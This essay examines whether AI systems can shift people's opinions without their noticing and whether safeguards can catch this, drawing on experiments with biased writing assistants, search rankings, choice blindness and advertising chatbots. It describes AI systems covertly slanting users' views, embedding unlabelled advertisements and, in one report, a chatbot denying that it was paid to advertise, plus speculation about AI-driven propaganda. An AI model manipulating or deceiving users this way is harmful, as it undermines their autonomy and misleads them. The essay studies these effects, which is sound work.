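# Undetected AI influence on human thought, and whether safeguards can work against it

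## What is the argument that undetected AI influence defeats safeguards?

Undetected AI influence is a change that an AI system causes in what a person believes, wants or decides, and that the person does not notice or does not trace to the system. It could defeat safeguards because the people who write the rules, run the tests and decide whether the protections work also use AI systems. If a system had already shifted their judgement, they could approve a protection that does nothing and feel sure that they had done well.

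Suppose a woman with mixed feelings about social media is writing a short post on whether it is good for society. Whenever she pauses, a writing assistant suggests a continuation, which she can accept or ignore. She does not know that the assistant's operator has instructed the language model to explain why social media is good. She accepts a few suggestions and writes most of the post herself. Afterwards she thinks a little better of social media than she would have without the assistant. If asked, she says that the suggestions were balanced and that the opinion is her own.

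In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had about a thousand people write with a language model that favoured one side of an issue for half of them and the opposite side for the rest. On average, people's opinions moved toward the model's, an effect the researchers call "latent persuasion". A model may favour an opinion without anyone intending it, and the favoured opinion may differ between users or products.

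### Influence, persuasion, manipulation, deception

Influence is the broadest of these terms and covers anything that changes what a person thinks or does. Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, including by giving good reasons. ("Latent persuasion" is therefore a slightly awkward name, since an accidental slant is not an attempt.) *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" in this broad sense and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, with aims that the target (the person being persuaded) can see, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation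 that deliberately causes a false belief, so someone who frightens a target with well-chosen truths may be manipulating without deceiving.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to the person's deliberation, which they argue every attempt causes, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only when the target's belief or behaviour changes in a way that is bad for the target.

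A safeguard is any rule, technical measure or procedure that people use to prevent, reveal or limit harmful AI influence. Examples include warning labels, laws and tests before release, such as the one Akbulut and colleagues ran on the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. Whether a law applies can depend on which of the two harms is meant. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It would presumably not cover the woman's slightly warmer view of social media.

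### The dispute over hiddenness

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that it does. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. They argue that hiddenness distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. People who give in to a good argument or a threat usually know what moved them, while people who are manipulated do not, and feel played when they find out. Moreover, a person who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other consideration.

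Open guilt trips are an obvious difficulty for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He hides nothing, but she feels terrible and cancels the trip. Klenk adds a digital case. Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Susser and colleagues reply that in cases of open guilt-tripping and temptation, they suspect somebody has usually tried to conceal the strategy and failed. That explanation fits Zaire's case less well, because nobody tried hard to disguise the advertisements.

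Klenk's further objection does not rest on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is manipulating would then depend on the buyer's alertness or luck, although the salesman acts the same way in either case. Klenk also thinks the view encourages people to blame victims for not looking hard enough, and encourages policymakers to educate the public when they should restrain the manipulators. One could repair the view by requiring only an attempt to hide. Klenk replies that Susser and colleagues reject that repair, but their text is less consistent than he suggests, since they also write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation".

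Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator picks a method for its effect and does not care whether it shows the target any reasons there may be for going along. Klenk later replaced carelessness with indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and plenty of manipulators plan carefully. He concedes that defining manipulation as hidden influence had one advantage, which was to separate it clearly from coercion. His account gives up that separation and lets coercion count as a kind of manipulation that also involves force.

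The argument about safeguards doesn't require settling this question. Both accounts require a manipulator with an aim, but the woman's assistant could have acquired its slant by accident and influenced her just as much. The argument depends instead on her failing to notice the influence.

### What goes unnoticed, and by whom

Failing to notice can mean missing any of three things:

- **The stimulus.** A message flashes past too quickly to see, or a news feed leaves a story out.
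- **The slant or purpose.** The person reads the text but does not see that it favours one side, or does not know what somebody wants from them.
- **The effect.** The person may know about the text and its slant, and still not realise that their own opinion has moved.

Participants in the writing experiment could plainly see the suggestions on the screen, but the slant was harder to see. Only 10% of those whose own opinion matched the model's noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted. Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed the participant's argument. About 34% of people with a matching opinion thought it had, compared with roughly 20% of those with an opposing one. So the people who were more likely to spot the slant were less likely to report an effect. They may have been partly right, since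 they also accepted fewer suggestions, but the pattern suggests that being aware of a slant should be treated separately from being aware of its effect.

Knowing about a slant does not guarantee protection from it either. Klenk's Zaire fully understands the advertisements. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a Cornell-led follow-up from 2026 in which participants' attitudes shifted despite the researchers' warnings about the assistant's bias.

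The participants mostly missed the influence, but the researchers found it by comparing them with about 500 people who wrote without an assistant. This comparison reveals a difference between groups but cannot establish that the assistant moved any particular person, partly because the researchers chose not to ask for opinions before the writing task, in case stating an opinion committed people to it. The researchers also knew which slant to look for because they had put it there. In ordinary use, nobody may know which slant to look for, and Jakesch and colleagues warn that a model's leanings can be opaque even to its developers. And if an influence reached everyone at once, there would be no unexposed group to compare with.

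That leaves two claims: that the target cannot detect the influence, and that nobody can, with any method. Evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second.

### The argument step by step

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI can change people's judgement without their noticing.
2. Feeling uninfluenced is no evidence of being uninfluenced, because an influenced person would feel the same.
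3. People who could themselves be targets design, run and judge safeguards.
4. So nobody can know that a safeguard works.

Step 1 is a claim about what AI systems can do, and experiments bear on it directly.

Step 2 is about evidence. The woman's sense that the opinion is her own would be there whether or not the assistant had moved her, so consulting that sense cannot settle which happened. In terms of probability, let $I$ stand for "she was influenced" and $F$ for "she feels uninfluenced". Step 2 amounts to

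$$P(F \mid I) = P(F \mid \text{not } I),$$

and from this it follows by Bayes' rule that $P(I \mid F) = P(I)$. Her feeling leaves the probability of influence exactly where it was. It does not lower that probability, and it does not raise it, so step 2 alone gives her no reason to think that an AI has got at her. It only takes away one reason for thinking that none has. (Philosophers use the term higher-order evidence for evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is. The claim in step 2 is that introspection, a person's own report of what they think and why, supplies none on this point.)

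A test like the one at Google DeepMind illustrates step 3. People have to choose which behaviours count as manipulative cues, decide that movement on a scale from 0 to 100 is a fair measure of changed belief, and judge whether the results are acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that years of talking to AI assistants had made a certain kind of flattery seem normal to all these people. They would leave it off the list of cues. They would then run the test honestly and competently, the model would pass, and an outside auditor equally used to such flattery would see nothing wrong.

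The illustration does not depend on any such influence having occurred. Step 4 rests on the idea that people who cannot rule out an influence on their own judgement cannot know that the judgement is sound. This requires two premises that the short form of the argument leaves out. The first is that knowledge requires ruling the influence out, not just having good grounds to think it unlikely. The second is that the influence could reach every person and method, because otherwise everybody else could rely on one it could not reach. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that "nobody can tell", not just that "the target cannot tell".

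A stronger version adds a fifth step:

5. So safeguards are pointless.

Step 5 moves from what people can know about safeguards to whether safeguards are worth having. This requires another premise, that a safeguard is worth nothing unless somebody can know that it works. A person could accept steps 1 through 4 and reject that premise, because a lock can hold even if its owner has no way of testing it.

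### Where the worry comes from

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer who writes on AI safety, described two ways AIs might corrupt human values. He started from a known weakness of machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. A deliberate search can also find inputs that trigger a failure, called adversarial examples. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust.

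Dai's first problem concerns AIs that are trying to help. Such an AI might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their values no longer give sensible answers. It might offer them irresistible options, like a much stronger form of video-game addiction. In trying to find out what people most want, it might in effect search for adversarial examples on their values. And if someone asked it for a moral argument, it might produce one that is wrong but extremely convincing. Because nobody in these examples means any harm, Dai thought that making an AI loyal to its user would not be enough.

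The second problem is deliberate corruption of people's values in a world where many AIs serve different owners. Dai argued that attack is easier than defence because an attacker can check whether the target has adopted the desired values and train an AI on that signal. A defender needs an AI that can tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how anyone would specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would keep manipulators out but sacrifice the person's own moral development. He added that people who think their values are simple have an advantage over people who are unsure of theirs, because they can tell their AI to block anything that might change those values.

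Dai left a good deal open. One critic asked what it could mean for values to be wrong if they are themselves the standard. He answered that they probably make sense only within a small region of possible situations and behave more or less at random outside it, and he admitted that he did not know how to state this formally. Another critic thought that explicit reasoning ought to catch what snap judgements miss. Dai granted that the two can check each other, and that this may often suffice against human manipulators, but he doubted that it would hold against much stronger optimisation. He had no measurements to offer on either side, and he was asking other researchers to take the problems into account in their plans for safe AI, which is a long way from calling safeguards pointless. (Whether outside help could rescue a person's judgement was a matter that he and the alignment researcher Paul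 Christiano also discussed.)

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, considered one of Dai's more alarming suggestions, that AI-driven propaganda could make everyone effectively insane, and thought it unlikely. He expected persuasion tools and defences to improve gradually, and was more interested in the effects of a modest shift in the balance between them. Some of the tools he listed already existed in weak form, including software that analyses which messages work on whom, feeds that select what people read, and chatbots. Others were more speculative, such as a coach that advises a human persuader during a conversation, or a drug mild enough that the target notices nothing. He also imagined inputs that would make their target switch sides outright, but presumed they would work only on AIs, because an attacker can copy an AI and experiment on the copy.

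Kokotajlo argued that the balance would shift toward persuaders because persuasion does not require AI that matches humans at everything, and because software can learn from millions of conversations, whereas human propagandists had slow and noisy feedback. People have defended themselves partly by learning to recognise old techniques, and tools that adapt faster than people learn to spot them would weaken that defence. Kokotajlo expected this to produce fewer and stronger ideologies, and a society somewhat worse at seeing its problems, including AI risk. He therefore thought it could become too late to reduce that risk well before any AI takes control of anything.

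Kokotajlo acknowledged that this was speculative. He did not know whether the balance had so far moved toward persuasion or defence, and he had not ruled out the extreme scenarios. He thought it improbable that the truth would win if every side had equally good tools, except in fields with suitable rules of debate. A reader objected that writing and radio had, over time, come to carry more truth and less propaganda. Kokotajlo put the chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment at about 5%, and asked for someone to investigate more thoroughly than he had.

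## Can people be influenced without noticing, AI aside?

Psychologists were collecting evidence for something like step 1 long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. (Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to change people's choices by changing how garments smelled.)

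These people could see the stockings and knew which pair they had picked, but they missed the connection between what they saw and what they picked. The same thing happened when 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the rate of the expected answers (Tide, in this example) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

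Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a cause judge which causes seem plausible instead of recalling the actual one. In one test, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, as one would expect if both groups were relying on the same common-sense theory. If this explanation is correct, people will often be right about an influence that is conspicuous and of a familiar kind.

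The closest case to a change of political opinion is a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson retell. High-school students who agreed with each other about busing (transporting children between schools to achieve racial integration) discussed it in groups of three. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently against them. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the students who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it, and nobody said that the discussion had changed their mind. The students had heard the arguments openly, and some may have been good, but they didn't notice that their opinions had changed.

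Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more. People might also report influences more accurately if they were coached or interrupted in the middle of a decision. The evidence concerns ordinary questions that people answer seconds or minutes later.

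### The bias blind spot

When the psychologist Elliot Aronson explained his theory to the participants in his experiments, they typically found it very plausible. They told him that many people had probably reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not.

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. They described several biases and asked people how prone they themselves and the average American were to each. People tended to rate themselves as less biased. In a further study, students rated their own qualities against those of their peers, then read that people commonly rate themselves too generously in such comparisons. Most insisted that their own ratings had been accurate.

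In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) traced the bias blind spot to people judging others by what they do but looking inward for bias in themselves, where they usually find none. Students who first read about the limits of introspection no longer claimed to be less biased than their peers. Teaching can therefore reduce the blind spot, but people who accept that they are as biased as everyone else may still fail to notice a particular bias at work.

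### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. Participants immediately detected only 13% of the 354 swaps. The figure was no more than 26% even when every sign of detection was counted, including what people said in an interview afterwards. Participants explained the swapped photographs with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the ones they had chosen. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, so they could not have been reporting their original reason. Others described the face they had actually chosen, which suggests that the original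 reason sometimes survived.

The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. The face experiment has one clear advantage over the stocking study, which is that it can show a particular person's explanation to be false, as when someone praises a feature that their chosen face lacked. The four-to-one ratio in the stocking study shows an influence only on the group.

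People can also fail to notice when their stated opinions are changed. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each person's stated moral views, and 69% of people missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) altered people's answers during a Swedish general election, on issues that divided the two main coalitions. People detected no more than 22% of the alterations.

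It is less clear whether such tricks change what people later think. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found shifts in attitudes that were still present a week later. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, an Argentine study from 2017, reports no change in voting intentions. Its participants were also less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't spotted the alteration, so they had registered something.

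Participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to reopen the question. In that study, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed the wrong picture eight times. Participants spoke up about 56% of the swaps. When the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been involved, people correctly picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not mentioned, with few false identifications. Nine of the ten participants who had never objected said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they did not mention.

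With black-and-white faces, however, a second group of 23 people later identified only 20 of their 68 unreported swaps. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither mentioned nor remembered. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or their pupils may respond to mismatches they are unaware of. Grassi and colleagues favour the first explanation, and estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of all the unreported swaps. They call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong for the original card trick, because they did not run it and a computer error is easier to suspect than a photograph changing in somebody's hand.

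In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. People may be more willing to contradict an experimenter who seems incompetent. Or they may doubt their own memory when the experimenter seems competent, in which case their trust is part of how the influence works.

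### What a good test of awareness requires

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, made the general criticism. Many experiments measure awareness too late, too crudely or about the wrong thing, so a participant's failure to report an influence does not show that the participant was unaware of it. They ask that a test of awareness meet four conditions:

- It should ask about the information that actually drove the behaviour.
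- It should come during the behaviour or immediately afterwards, before people forget.
- It should give people a good chance to retrieve what they know, for example by restoring the cues they had when they decided.
- Its result should not depend on things that have no bearing on the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter.

Silence in a choice-blindness experiment clearly fails the last condition, and the stocking study may not meet the first. Suppose people compared the pairs from left to right and, seeing no difference, chose the last one they looked at. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested a shopping habit of this sort. Position would then matter only through the order of comparison. People who said they had been comparing quality would be telling the truth, and an interviewer who asked about position would be asking about the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025)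 similarly argues that sceptics about introspection confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, when only the process is a proper target for introspection.

This supports the shoppers' introspection more than their ability to notice influence. A seller who wanted to promote a particular pair could have put it on the right, and the shoppers would not have known that the arrangement mattered. The argument about safeguards depends on whether people can notice what caused their choice.

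Better questions can also overcount awareness. When Nisbett and Wilson asked students specifically about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words nobody reported an effect, and for one word more than twice as many students reported an effect as the pairs had probably influenced. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited his hint. But some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. At least some people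 who correctly identify an influence when questioned this way may therefore be guessing.

Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. In *But What If the Default Is Defaulting?*, a reply to Newell and Shanks, Hassin and Milyavsky objected to treating conscious explanations as the default until somebody disproves them. Their objection seems fair. A bad awareness test leaves open whether people were aware, so Newell and Shanks's criticism of such tests is not evidence of awareness.

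### Biased search results

Search rankings offer a more realistic setting, since people routinely use them to form opinions. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) describes five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, who researched election candidates on a mock search engine whose rankings favoured one side. The researchers reported that biased rankings could shift voting preferences by 20% or more. When they disguised the bias by placing a result for the other candidate near the top, they could reduce the number of participants who showed any awareness of it to zero. In a larger experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, 8.6% recognised the bias, and their preferences shifted further than those of the other participants.

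*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) repeated the procedure on three topics outside elections, with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong views. Participants had up to 15 minutes to search through 30 real web pages. The rankings favored one side, favored the other, or alternated between the two. The table combines the two groups that saw biased rankings.

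| Topic | Chose the favoured view before | After | Reported increase | Increase as a share of everyone in the biased groups | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 124 of 246 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 points | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 136 of 286 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 points | 50.3% |
| Origins of sexual orientation | 135 of 252 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 points | 28.6% |

The reported increase is a percentage of the people who already held the favoured view, so it looks about twice as large as the change in the whole group. A net shift of 10 to 15 people in every hundred after one search is still substantial, though nobody measured whether it lasted.

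It is harder to judge how many participants noticed the bias. Epstein and Li asked participants whether anything about the experiment had bothered them, and looked for mentions of bias in the answers. They did not ask about bias directly because leading questions inflate the count. But people can notice bias without being bothered by it, so the true share who noticed may well be higher. Even those who noticed may have missed the effect on their own opinions.

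The 2024 experiments are a close replication by the same lead researcher, on data from 2016. An independent test gave less support to the idea that order itself changes attitudes. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) kept the set of results balanced, varied only the ranking, and found no difference in attitude change. Their exploratory analysis suggested that people moved toward whichever view dominated the pages they examined. Ranking may therefore matter mainly when it changes what people read. People would then be influenced by arguments they could see, without questioning how those arguments were selected.

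Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025), in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, combined several sources of bias. People who knew almost nothing about two Australian politicians used imitations of Google, X and the voice assistant Alexa, in random order. Among the 365 who received slanted content, the number voting for the favoured candidate rose 42.4% above its starting level after one platform, 56.5% after two and 66.7% after all three. But on the imitation of X, the slant was a prominent alert that the other candidate had spent taxpayers' money on a holiday, a story the researchers attached to whichever politician they wanted to harm. Part of the total effect therefore came from people believing a plainly visible, damaging report.

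### Messages nobody perceives

A subliminal stimulus is one too brief or faint for a person to consciously perceive. Popular fear of subliminal messages owes much to James Vicary, an American market researcher. In 1957 he claimed to have flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen of a New Jersey cinema for a fraction of a millisecond at a time. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. He never published a proper account of the experiment, and an attempt to repeat it found no such increase. In 1962 he admitted to *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything.

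*The Cargo-Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) describes a test by Canadian television in 1958. The broadcaster flashed "Phone Now" 352 times during a popular programme, and telephone use did not go up. It then invited viewers to guess the message. None of the nearly 500 who wrote in got it right, but almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard of Vicary.

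Subliminal perception is real, at least in the laboratory. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams flashed words too briefly for people to read, and the words affected how people classified the next word they saw. Their *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (1996) reports that for this to happen, the second word had to appear within about a tenth of a second. Ruch, Züst and Henke found a much longer effect in *Subliminal Messages Exert Long-Term Effects on Decision-Making* (2016). Unseen pairings of faces with occupations swayed people's guesses about those individuals' incomes almost half an hour later, a result the researchers called unprecedented.

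Subliminal messages have small effects on what people buy or do. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Trappey pooled 23 experiments on subliminal advertising and consumer choice and found a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006), Karremans, Stroebe and Claus got people to favour a brand of iced tea by flashing its name, but only people who were already thirsty.

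Priming research studies how exposure to a word or idea affects later behaviour. In many priming experiments, people can read the words but don't connect them with what they do next, so these experiments don't test subliminal messages. Weingarten and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, pooled 133 studies, some with visible words and some with subliminal ones. On average, the primed and comparison groups differed by about 0.35 standard deviations, or roughly a third of the usual spread between individuals. They thought selective publication had inflated this figure only slightly.

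Failed replications are a reason to be wary of claims that people can be influenced without noticing. In a famous 1996 experiment, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?*, timed walkers with infrared sensors and could not reproduce the effect. In a second experiment, the slowing appeared only when the experimenters expected it.

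The evidence that messages people never perceive can strongly control them is therefore weak, but step 1 doesn't depend on such messages. People are often wrong about why they think something even when they can see the stockings in front of them or hear the arguments face to face. Newell and Shanks's criticism reduces the number of such cases but doesn't eliminate them.

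## What have experiments found about AI influence that people do not notice?

Most experiments on hidden AI influence resemble the stocking study more than the flashed cinema messages, because participants can read everything the system writes. Researchers check whether participants notice that the system favours one side, or that it has changed their minds.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two such experiments with 2,582 people. This Cornell-led work follows up the 2023 study of writing about social media. The researchers preregistered both experiments, which means they recorded their plans before collecting data. This makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

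### Biased autocomplete

In the first experiment, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group had an assistant running on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour standardised tests. As they typed, the assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could add to the essay by pressing the tab key. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion of standardised testing in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose.

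On a five-point scale, people who had written with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. Reading the list also told people things they hadn't known but had a weaker effect, so the assistant did more than inform them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think the difference arose partly because the assistant led people to put its views into their own essays. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that several explanations would fit. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, work out what they think from what they wrote, or recall the favoured arguments more easily afterwards. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

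About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. They chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the others from the start. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's position than average, and would be expected to finish further from it too. Instead, they finished closer to it than the people who wrote alone. Self-selection is therefore more likely to have reduced the measured effect than to have caused it.

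People can also take up an idea without accepting the suggested words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) compares the topics of an assistant's suggestions with those of the finished essays. The assistant that favoured social media often mentioned global connectivity, while the critical one repeatedly mentioned addiction, bullying and loneliness. People's essays leaned toward the same topics, though less strongly. The essays presumably included some accepted suggestions, so this comparison does not isolate the ideas that people put into their own words. Still, someone who rejects a suggestion about loneliness and then writes her own sentence about it would count as having accepted nothing.

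In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The first experiment had not recorded opinions in advance. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw its suggestions moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while people who wrote alone did not move. Existing differences between the groups are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The experiment still does not show which individuals the assistant influenced, because anyone's answers can drift over a few weeks.

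The 2023 experiment had found a smaller-looking effect with an older model, GPT-3. After the writing task, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Jakesch and colleagues report this as an effect size, usually written $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of the exposed group} - \text{average of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

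The favourable assistant produced a $d$ of 0.22 and the critical one 0.19. If opinions followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that the average exposed person agreed with the assistant's view more than about 58% of the comparison group did, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

The effect on what people wrote was larger, at about 0.5. Participants were paid by the task, and the fastest writers followed the assistant most, so some may have accepted its sentences to finish quickly. But haste is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the assistant still affected the writing of those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences ($d$ = 0.34).

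### What the awareness questions measured

Roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions in the 2026 experiments called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or argument. These questions closely follow those of Jakesch and colleagues, who asked people in 2023 how far they agreed with the statements "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" and "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument."

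Each statement combines two claims. Someone who found the suggestions reasonable but noticed they were one-sided would have no clear way to answer. Likewise, an assistant might change the argument in an essay without changing what its writer thinks. The questions also came after the opinion survey, so people had to remember their impressions for a few minutes. The questions are more direct than waiting for people to volunteer a suspicion, but they are fairly crude by the standards Newell and Shanks set for awareness tests.

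Another problem with treating the denials as mistakes is that many of them could be true. If an assistant moved a quarter of its users by two points each and left the rest alone, the average shift would be half a point, and three quarters of the users would be right to say that it had not influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant that favoured social media added about ten people in every hundred to those who called social media good. A larger share said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, so these totals don't rule out that everyone who changed their mind knew the assistant had influenced them.

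A detail in the 2023 paper makes that unlikely. At the end of the study, the researchers asked people what they had thought of social media before taking part. The assistants were assigned at random, so the groups should have given similar answers on average. But the assistant's slant shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Jakesch and colleagues mention this only as a flaw in their estimate of people's original opinions, yet it resembles what happened to the high-school students who discussed busing and then misremembered which side they had been on. People who knew the assistant had changed their minds could have reported their old opinion correctly, and at least some seem not to have.

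Participants probably did not move toward the assistant's view to please the researchers. When asked what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, so most did not know what the researchers were testing.

### Warnings that did not help

Some participants in the second 2026 experiment received a warning about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others received an explanation straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar measures had worked against misinformation.

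What the warning told people matters, and accounts of it differ. Science News likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which users see so often that they may stop reading it. Mor Naaman, the Cornell information scientist who worked on both studies, described a stronger warning to Scientific American, saying the researchers had told people to be careful because the AI would be biased, or had been.

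Even after a clear warning of that kind, a person who wants to correct for a bias has to know which way it pushed her and how far. If she does not feel that her opinion has moved, she will see nothing to correct. The same is true of the explanation afterwards, and by then she has also written an essay containing the assistant's arguments. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each biased suggestion.

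Naaman now uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This at least gives him a record of what he thought before the AI could influence him. Nobody has tested whether the habit protects people.

### Chatbots that advertise

Advertising is an obvious reason to slant a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a relevant product from a list of more than 6,500, and mentioned it where it seemed to fit. For instance, a teacher who asked for a cover letter got one that praised the design tool Canva as part of the teacher's hobbies.

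The researchers gave 179 people a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Depending on the group, its answers contained no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. People used it for about half an hour, believing that the study was about chatbot personality. In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands in the answers, depending on the version. Fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers seem better sourced.

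About half of the people whose chatbot carried a "Sponsored" label said they had not noticed it. The label was a small blue link in the corner of each answer, so its design may explain this more than a general tendency to overlook labels does. Some people did recognize the advertising, including around 18 who asked the chatbot about it and one who complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

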